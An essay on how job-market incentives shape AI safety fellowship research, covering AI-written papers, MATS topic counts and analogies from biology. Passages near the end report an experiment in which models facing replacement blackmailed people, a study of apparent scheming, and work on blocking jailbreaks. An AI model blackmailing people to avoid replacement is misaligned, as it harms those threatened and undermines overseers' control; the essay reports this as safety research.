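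Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored than another improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding about $26 less. Workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better, and those who were hired were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, the same difference in tailoring was equivalent to bidding about $15 less. Proposals from the platform's own AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star rating. The time a worker spent on a proposal still did, but employers couldn't see it.

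The claim about who gets hired comes from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert estimated a model like Spence's on data from before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals from it entirely. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody observed these changes in the real market, where proposals still had some influence in 2024. "Ability" is also an estimate, which depends on workers' effort on their proposals and the prices they charged.

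Part of the simulated effect comes from price competition. Abler workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose jobs to cheaper rivals once they can't show that they are better. Fellowships usually pay everyone the same stipend, which removes that disadvantage. The other part of the effect applies more readily to fellowships. Employers had little besides the proposal to judge ability by, since the other information they could see, such as a worker's reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

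Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform's AI writing tool, which only workers with certain paid memberships could use. They compared workers with and without access before and after the tool's launch in April 2023, and found that access made cover letters better tailored, especially for people whose earlier letters had been poorly tailored. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers who had recently hired for similar work adjusted more than others. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, and Cui, Dias and Ye warn that this shift may favour established workers over newcomers.

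Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed. This suggests that employers who lose one signal can sometimes manage with another, at least for a while. It doesn't refute the simulation, because the data end five months after the launch and letters had kept some of their value.

Experiments elsewhere found smaller or mixed effects. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, estimate that applicants' access to ChatGPT made employers and start-up investors 4–9% less accurate at screening them. Accuracy improved for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because AI removed language mistakes that had hidden their expertise. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, particularly those of weaker applicants, but didn't get applicants more interviews.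 The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about.

By late 2026 there were signs that research papers, like cover letters, were losing their value as a hiring credential. Papers could have kept their value for longer because they used to take months to produce, whereas a proposal on Freelancer.com took a minute or two to write even before AI.

### AI-written papers and what venues did

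arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Gault (2026) reports that its volunteer moderators were seeing more thin papers, more articles split from a single study and more dense, AI-written text. Conferences grew even faster. Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, and shared another researcher's post reporting that this was more than in all the conference's previous years combined. The field itself is growing and AI also speeds up honest research, so these totals don't reveal how many papers are worthless.

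Some papers were certainly submitted before they were ready. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten preprints that label some of their own results as placeholders or leave them blank. Shah cautions that this doesn't prove that AI wrote them or that anyone meant to deceive. A year earlier, the AI-detection company GPTZero scanned 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 and found obviously invented citations in 50. Three to five reviewers had already assessed each of those papers, and most missed the invented citations. Some of the papers had average scores of 8 out of 10. GPTZero has a commercial reason to publicise such cases, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists.

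Conferences have mostly punished specific faults instead of AI use in general. For its 2026 conference, ICLR rejected offending papers without full review, but only if its area chairs found concrete evidence. It used detectors only to choose which papers they should check. NeurIPS was stricter in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for an opinion. It reasoned that readers of a recognisably AI-generated paper can't know whether the authors checked every line or had the ideas themselves, and that there were too many such papers to rely on authors' assurances.

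arXiv tightened its rules in stages. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. From January 2026, new authors needed an endorsement from an existing author, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output, and CERN Courier (2026) gives invented references and leftover instructions from the model as examples of the evidence required. In October it limited each person to two new submissions a month.

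Editors at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) checked more directly, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026). They asked authors basic questions about their own papers, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the text supported a claim in the abstract, and some couldn't answer. TMLR has also introduced submission quotas, after single-author papers increased 13-fold in a year, according to one of the people behind the quotas. That person was commenting on *An analysis of AI generated content*, a LessWrong post about submissions in mechanistic interpretability, a popular subject among people entering AI safety. Another commenter complained that concern for reputation used to discourage careless work, but that most authors in the new flood of papers don't care about theirs.

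### Which signals lose value

The number of preprints on a CV has probably lost the most value as a hiring credential. Nobody reviews a preprint's content before it appears, and AI saves the most effort for people who couldn't have written a competent paper alone. Workshop papers have a similar problem, because their reviewers have little time to check whether the experiments took place.

Acceptance at a leading conference is a more robust credential, but it becomes weaker when papers are easy to produce, because applicants can submit more of them. A typical paper rejected from NeurIPS 2021 had a 15% chance of being accepted by another committee. Someone who submits ten papers of that standard, each with an independent 15% chance, has an 80% chance of at least one acceptance. The employer sees the acceptance but not the rejections, which conferences usually keep private. Submission quotas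 help by limiting the number of attempts, and employers can get some of the same benefit by asking applicants for everything they submitted that year.

Conferences can respond to the extra submissions by accepting the same share as before, which makes acceptances more common, or the same number, which makes conferences more selective. The 2021 results suggest that being more selective would make their decisions more arbitrary. The damage would be smaller if most of the new submissions are bad, since reviewers are fairly good at recognising poor papers. But GPTZero's examples with high scores suggest that some poor papers no longer look poor.

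Like papers, take-home work tests can be faked with AI. MATS applicants who were caught misusing AI had received high scores. A supervised test is much harder to fake. If the job involves working with AI agents, the employer can allow them in the test and watch how the candidate checks their output.

Asking applicants about their own paper also works well when papers are easy to produce, and takes perhaps an hour. When TMLR questioned people about their submissions, it found some who hadn't understood them. An employer can also ask about the decisions behind the project, as some interviewers in AI safety already do. If every candidate gets comparable questions and the interviewer scores the answers consistently, this becomes a structured interview, the method with the highest average in the meta-analysis. A candidate can use AI to prepare, but if they can defend every decision in a paper,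 they have at least shown that they understand it. The interview is less useful for finding out who had the original idea.

Papers written before AI could do much of the work keep their value as evidence, as do references from mentors who saw the candidate do the research. Both favour people who are already established, as does arXiv's rule that newcomers now need an existing author's endorsement before posting a first preprint. A paper used to be one of the few ways for someone without contacts to impress an employer. They may now need to produce something that strangers can test and use, such as a tool that other researchers adopt or a result that another team reproduces.

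## Observed effects on the research that gets done

Nobody seems to have compared job seekers' AI safety projects with those of similar people who don't need a job, which would test whether hiring changes the research. The evidence comes from counts of fellows' topics, testimony from fellows and mentors, and studies of other sciences. The table sorts this evidence by predicted effect.

| Predicted effect | Within AI safety | In other sciences |
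|---|---|---|
| Shorter projects | Testimony only, and fellowships fix the length anyway | Analogous: biologists finish faster when they have rivals |
| Safer questions | Testimony only | Analogous: biologists explore more when funders tolerate failure |
| Topics that employers fund | Direct counts of topics, but not of motives | – |
| Few published null results | – | Analogous: null results are more common when journals accept studies in advance |
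| Less replication | One counterexample | A simulation |
| A change of topic after getting a job | – | Analogous: biologists change direction after getting secure funding |

### Searching under the streetlight

When MATS published its 2024 study of the people employers wanted, one critic replied that research within the current approach to machine learning is "inevitably streetlighting", and that newcomers should know this. The word comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. The critic accepted that this research is more tractable, is better funded and gives quicker feedback, but argued that none of this makes it more likely to solve the hardest problems.

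The critic blamed funding more than ambition. On this account, funders rely on people they trust, whose opinions reflect thousands of small remarks about what counts as important. A young researcher who wants to spend three years on a problem without a plan can't get funded, so few people try, and funders see no demand. The critic said this was an assumption and could be wrong.

An interpretability researcher partly agreed, saying that the subject has room for harder questions but that many people now working on it don't understand the alignment problem well enough to notice when they are avoiding those questions. Another reader thought the field was so small that nobody had yet reached many of the questions, and expected the most useful research to begin with someone trying something very simple and getting a surprising result. If that is right, a newcomer's simple first project isn't a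 sign of distortion.

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) explains how streetlighting could spread even if nobody chose a project to impress an employer. It describes two hypothetical newcomers. Alice works on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He gets modest results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

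A count of researchers' topics can't show whether newcomers chose easier problems to get a job or whether those who chose harder ones left the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easier one. After six months, 10% of the first group and 80% of the second have results, and everyone else leaves. That leaves five people on the hard problem and 40 on the easier one, so 89% of those who remain work on the easier problem. The count would look the same if 89% of newcomers had picked the easier problem to get a job. Data on first projects would distinguish the two explanations, because first projects would be evenly split if the imbalance came from people leaving.

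Wentworth also thinks that newcomers flinch from hard problems because they don't know how to begin, and wants the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. Recruiting them would help only if people avoid hard problems because they lack ability, not because they need a job. Wentworth assumes in the essay that most AI safety research is streetlighting, and leaves the arguments to other posts. One later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is a sensible preference for tractable problems, and that the essay was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows. Another found the account of flinching insightful, but thought people could also do great work by following their curiosity.

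### Selection for output

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* applies similar logic to research methods. In its simulation, laboratories that publish quickly spread their habits. An invented example shows how this can favour carelessness. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true and all laboratories detect 80% of the true ones. A careful laboratory tests 100 hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, so on average it has 8 correct findings and 4.5 wrong ones. In the same time, a careless laboratory tests 120 but wrongly confirms 20% of the false ones, giving it 9.6 correct findings and 21.6 wrong ones. Although 69% of its findings are wrong, it has about two and a half times as many to publish, so its students get the jobs if universities hire by counting papers.

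The simulation has held up under some checking. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes an attempt to rebuild it without the original researchers' help. Smaldino and McElreath (2023), who created the simulation, corrected a coding error that kept a laboratory's replication rate from affecting its success. They report that their conclusions still hold.

A simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, not how real researchers behave. This one also needs many generations of laboratories to produce its result, so it doesn't describe what happens within a three-month project. It is more relevant to a series of cohorts, because successful fellows can become mentors and pass on their habits. But mentors who know the fellows can reward careful work, whereas laboratories in the simulation get no credit for it.

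The simulation assumes that researchers rarely publish negative results. *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, a 2019 follow-up, cites evidence that such results are much more common when journals accept studies based on their plans, before the results are known. This suggests that many negative results go unpublished under the usual process, although researchers may also use advance acceptance for different kinds of studies. Fellowships could copy the idea. MATS already grades research plans, which gives fellows some credit before they have results.

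### Problems that leaders can understand

Crowding into recognisable topics might do harm beyond the neglect of other topics. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which is different from an employer being able to judge a project quickly. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see that a legible problem is unsolved, so solving it removes a reason to wait and leaves less time to solve problems that leaders don't recognise.

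For example, suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as researchers solve one well-known problem. Solving it will take 24 months, or 12 if many newcomers join. A second, obscure problem will take 18 months. Without the newcomers, researchers solve both before the release. With them, the company releases the system six months before anyone solves the obscure problem. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems can have low or even negative value, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

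One reader doubted that leaders would wait, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". The reader also worried that legible problems might usually be the important ones, in which case following Dai's advice would lead scarce researchers to work on fruitless questions. Dai also discusses Paul Christiano's objection that researchers may have to solve some legible problems before they can make progress on obscure ones.

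Dai expects researchers and funders to overlook many of the same problems as company leaders. If employers do too, applicants have a career reason to avoid the problems Dai considers most valuable. But an employer can find a project easy to judge even when the problem is obscure. An employer could quickly assess a clean experiment that reveals a danger no company leader had thought about, but might need days to assess a confused attempt at a famous problem. Even if Dai is right about which problems matter, hiring may not steer people away from them.

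### Researchers who might have done something else

Hiring may also affect how many people do research. Christopher Clay, who compiled the dataset of 647 fellows, counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, only three of them for people who don't want to be researchers. None of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet 25 leaders in effective altruism, surveyed about which skills the movement most needed to recruit, ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement highest.

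Clay argues that this produces too many researchers. Someone who is better than 94% of people at research might be better than 99% at government work, but most of the programmes they find will ask them to prove themselves as a researcher. This gives them a reason to write papers that neither they nor the field particularly needs. Ryan Kidd, in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), also argues that researchers and prolific writers have more status than people who start organisations, which pushes potential founders out of the field. Kidd helps run MATS and acknowledges a conflict of interest.

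An experienced hiring manager disagreed with part of Clay's argument. This person would choose a former researcher over a professional manager for a senior management job, because they thought it much easier to teach a researcher to manage people than to teach a manager enough about the technical work to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and Clay replied that the hiring manager had persuaded him. Research experience may therefore be useful training for some people who later stop doing research. Nobody in the discussion had data on how many fellows would have preferred another kind of work.

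### Which topics fellows chose

MATS has published enough about its cohorts to show roughly how their mix of research topics changed. In the table, "oversight and control" means research on supervising AI systems and limiting the harm that untrustworthy ones can do.

| Cohort | What MATS counted | Largest topic | Share for interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Projects | Evaluations and demonstrations, about 33% | About 20%, for one branch of it |
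| Winter 2023–24 | Presentations | Interpretability, 52% | 52% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows | Oversight and control, 31% | 23% |
| Winter 2026 | Posters | Interpretability, 31% | 31% |

The figures for the first cohort come from MATS's *Summer 2023*, and those for the second come from Rocket and colleagues. The third set comes from MATS's account of how it selects mentors, and MATS (2026) lists the winter 2026 posters. The categories and units differ between sources, so small changes mean little.

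A single mentor explains much of the apparent crowding into interpretability in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort. Kidd put interpretability at 44% of the cohort's research, counted by fellow, or about 28 of the 63 fellows. Ten of them worked with Neel Nanda. MATS later decided that the cohort had contained too much of one branch of interpretability and planned to take fewer mentors who worked on it. A year later, interpretability as a whole made up 23% of the research.

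That decline resulted from MATS's choice of mentors, regardless of what applicants wanted. For winter 2024–25, MATS accepted 7 of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors (29%), compared with 11 of the 18 who worked on oversight and control (61%). Twelve advisers rated the prospective mentors from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those with an average of at least 7, then added some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. For neglected subjects, it paid special attention to advisers who specialised in them.

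Kidd's answer to the streetlight objection relies partly on this policy. He said that MATS had supported several theoretical research programmes and wanted more, but that experienced mentors for them were scarce. MATS also worries about steering the field by accident. In early 2024 it had about 60 fellows and estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers.

The policy makes any one topic less likely to dominate, but it still gives some employers a say in what newcomers study. The advisers included Nanda of Google DeepMind, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Only one of the twelve advisers worked on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents reason and make decisions. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS made the final decisions.

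Broad categories can also obscure changes in the research within them. MATS accepted 6 of the 15 researchers who applied to mentor projects on "agency" for winter 2024–25, close to the average acceptance rate. But one reader of a later list of five agency mentors thought that only two were studying the basic principles of agency, and counted six such mentors in an early cohort that was smaller overall. This is one person's classification, but it fits Kidd's observation that MATS mentors have become more empirical.

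One project in the winter 2026 posters is a counterexample to the prediction that fellows avoid re-examining earlier work. It revisited experiments in which AI models seemed to pretend to share their developers' goals, and found that what looked like scheming might have been an attempt to please the researchers. A result like that can also help a career, because it challenges something many people have read.

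### When the employer sets the question

In some fellowships, the organisation that might hire the fellows also proposes their research questions. At Anthropic, for example, mentors pitch ideas that fit the company's priorities, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. The resulting projects are weak evidence of what the fellows would have studied otherwise. Any career motive would have more influence earlier, when people decide whether to apply to Anthropic or to a programme with different priorities.

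Guidance from a company mentor can make a fellow's research more useful, because the mentor knows what the company needs. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) using only a handful of examples. Anthropic says the work became a key part of the protections it used when releasing more capable models. But if the company is wrong about which questions matter, its fellows will probably work on the wrong ones.

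Anthropic's fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict over their goals, models from several developers behaved harmfully, and some blackmailed people.

Like the owl experiment, this project could plausibly serve as a credential, as training and as a contribution to safety. An employer can understand the result from one sentence, and the fellows practiced designing tests and running them on many models.

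The blackmail experiment gives company leaders a concrete example of a danger they might otherwise find abstract. It could make the problem more legible in Dai's sense, though it doesn't show how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Such a demonstration is valuable partly because it is easy to understand, so the fellow can impress employers and help the field with the same work. A theorem that takes experts a month to understand might be just as valuable, but most employers wouldn't spend that long on it.

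Anthropic selected these examples from the work of more than 200 fellows, so they show what is possible but not what is typical. A company could advertise the same five projects whether 5 or 60 out of 100 served all three purposes. A random sample of 30 projects would be more informative. If independent reviewers found that none of the 30 served all three purposes, the true share would probably be below 10%.

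### Racing and patience in biology

Fellows who choose a popular topic may have to hurry to publish before another team. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies such races among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In its model, taking more time improves the research but raises the risk that a rival publishes first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper is worth 10 to its authors now or 12 after another month's work, but nothing if someone else publishes first. If the chance of being beaten that month is 10%, waiting is worth 10.8 on average and the authors should keep working. If the chance is 25%, waiting is worth 9 and they should publish now. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work.

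Hill and Stein tested the prediction using the field's database of results, which includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Structures that had looked more promising beforehand attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. The effects were weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures since the database began in 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

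AI safety lacks a comparison like this one between scientists in different jobs. However, these biologists were competing for credit for a discovery, not for a first job, and a three-month fellowship ends on a fixed date whether or not there is a rival. The finding probably applies best to popular questions that several teams are working on at once. It suggests that ambitious newcomers might choose the more important question and then do it badly, which is a different danger from the one in the hypothetical choice between projects A and B.

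Funding that lasts longer and allows for more failure might reduce both problems. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two groups of accomplished biologists in the United States. One group was funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and gives scientists freedom to experiment. The other relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health, which had short review cycles, fixed goals and little tolerance for failure.

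Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group to resemble the Howard Hughes scientists, then compared how each group's work changed over time. In a hypothetical case, if the Howard Hughes scientists went from two highly cited papers every five years to five, while the comparison group went from two to three, the programme's estimated effect would be two extra papers every five years. The study found that the Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and that their research moved in new directions.

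The institute didn't choose scientists at random, so it may have picked people who were already about to do their best work. The scientists also got freedom, prestige and tolerance of failure together, so it's hard to tell which of these mattered. They already had successful careers, while many fellows are still learning to run experiments and benefit from quick feedback.

Azoulay told MIT News that researchers have to believe that "short-term failure will not be punished", but a fellowship can't promise this on behalf of other employers. Anthropic hires from its own fellowship, so it could tell fellows that a well-run project with no publishable result won't count against them, and then hire some people whose projects failed. MATS's extensions also help by giving many fellows more time before they need a job.

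### What fellows and mentors report

It is hard to find clear public accounts by fellows who gave up a preferred project for a publishable one. Fellows who want a job have little reason to write one, since an employer might read it. Mentors can speak more freely, and one MATS mentor wrote that even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking carefully, the fellows' careers benefit most from legible projects.

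This mentor had done the opposite as an intern in 2017, spending three months mostly thinking about AI safety. The internship led to some blog posts but nothing outsiders would easily recognise as an achievement. The mentor believed it had encouraged deeper thinking later, though it was hard to say how much. For a recent MATS cohort, the mentor therefore picked people who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without feeling they had to produce something legible. The results were not yet known.

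The same mentor thought a large majority of the projects at a MATS poster session were fairly shallow, but accepted that deep work is hard to finish in three months. An applicant with no technical background said that most mentors seemed to want help testing specific hypotheses, and hardly any offered time to read, think and develop a question. In both accounts, the programme's structure limits what fellows can do, even before job prospects influence their choices.

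Simon Lermen, who attended MATS in 2023 and 2025, suspected that some people apply because the programme looks good on a CV. Lermen wanted MATS to say more bluntly that AI could kill everyone, which might put such people off. Some of the 2025 fellows had apparently never thought much about that risk, though Lermen believed most were very concerned about it.

One reader replied that fellows can do useful work without sharing this concern, for instance by building tools for other researchers. This reader argued that senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so they mainly need people with strong technical skills. Another reader doubted that the field has many ideas likely to solve the central problem. If the first reader is right, a fellow who carries out a mentor's well-defined project may be doing the most useful work available, even though this is also the best way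 to get a job.

In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors rated how committed each fellow was to reducing risk from AI. A score of 5 out of 10 meant the fellow might switch to something else entirely if the work became too inconvenient. Among fellows who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at one of the leading AI companies, compared with 27% of the others.

These percentages probably represent five of eight fellows and 13 of 48. With numbers that small, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in 16. Less committed fellows may have been more interested in working with companies that could offer them well-paid jobs, or mentors at the companies may have judged commitment more strictly. MATS thought both explanations were probably true. The median score was 8, so most fellows struck the mentors who had chosen them as strongly committed.

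### Several reasons for the same project

A MATS fellow who studies interpretability under a mentor at Google DeepMind may want a job there, but the mentor also picked someone who could help with the mentor's own research. In winter 2023–24, mentors most often shaped their fellows' projects, and some assigned the topic or offered a list. Funders also had influence, because the amount MATS could raise depended partly on their enthusiasm for its mentors.

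The ten-week deadline for producing results also gives fellows good reason to continue an established line of research, whether or not anyone is hiring. Fellows in that cohort also showed little interest in discussing which problems matter most. The typical fellow attended four of the seven weekly strategy discussions, and 57% would have preferred fewer. A reader of a later exchange about such sessions suspected that fellows skip them because they are competing for extension funding.

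The fellow may also believe that interpretability is important. When MATS asked 23 fellows from that cohort which organisations they wanted to meet at a careers fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, thought this was reasonable because those companies had some of the best teams in the subjects many fellows were studying. Another reader suspected that some people wanted to join the companies because of their research, while others chose that research because they wanted to join.

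Counting projects by topic doesn't show whether applicants choose topics to get jobs or for other reasons. If MATS accepts fewer interpretability mentors, there will be fewer interpretability projects, even if every applicant wants a job in interpretability. Applicants' choice of mentor should show their preferences more clearly. In winter 2023–24, mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. MATS could check whether mentors receive more applications in years when their employers are hiring. A rise would suggest that jobs matter to applicants, provided the mentor's research hadn't also become better known that year.

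Asking fellows why they chose a topic might not show whether job prospects influenced them, either. One critic of the AI companies estimates that they employ more than half of the field's talent, and argues that their incentives influence what the whole field believes about how hard alignment is. If that is true, a fellow could honestly say they chose a topic because it is important, and believe that partly because of where the jobs are.
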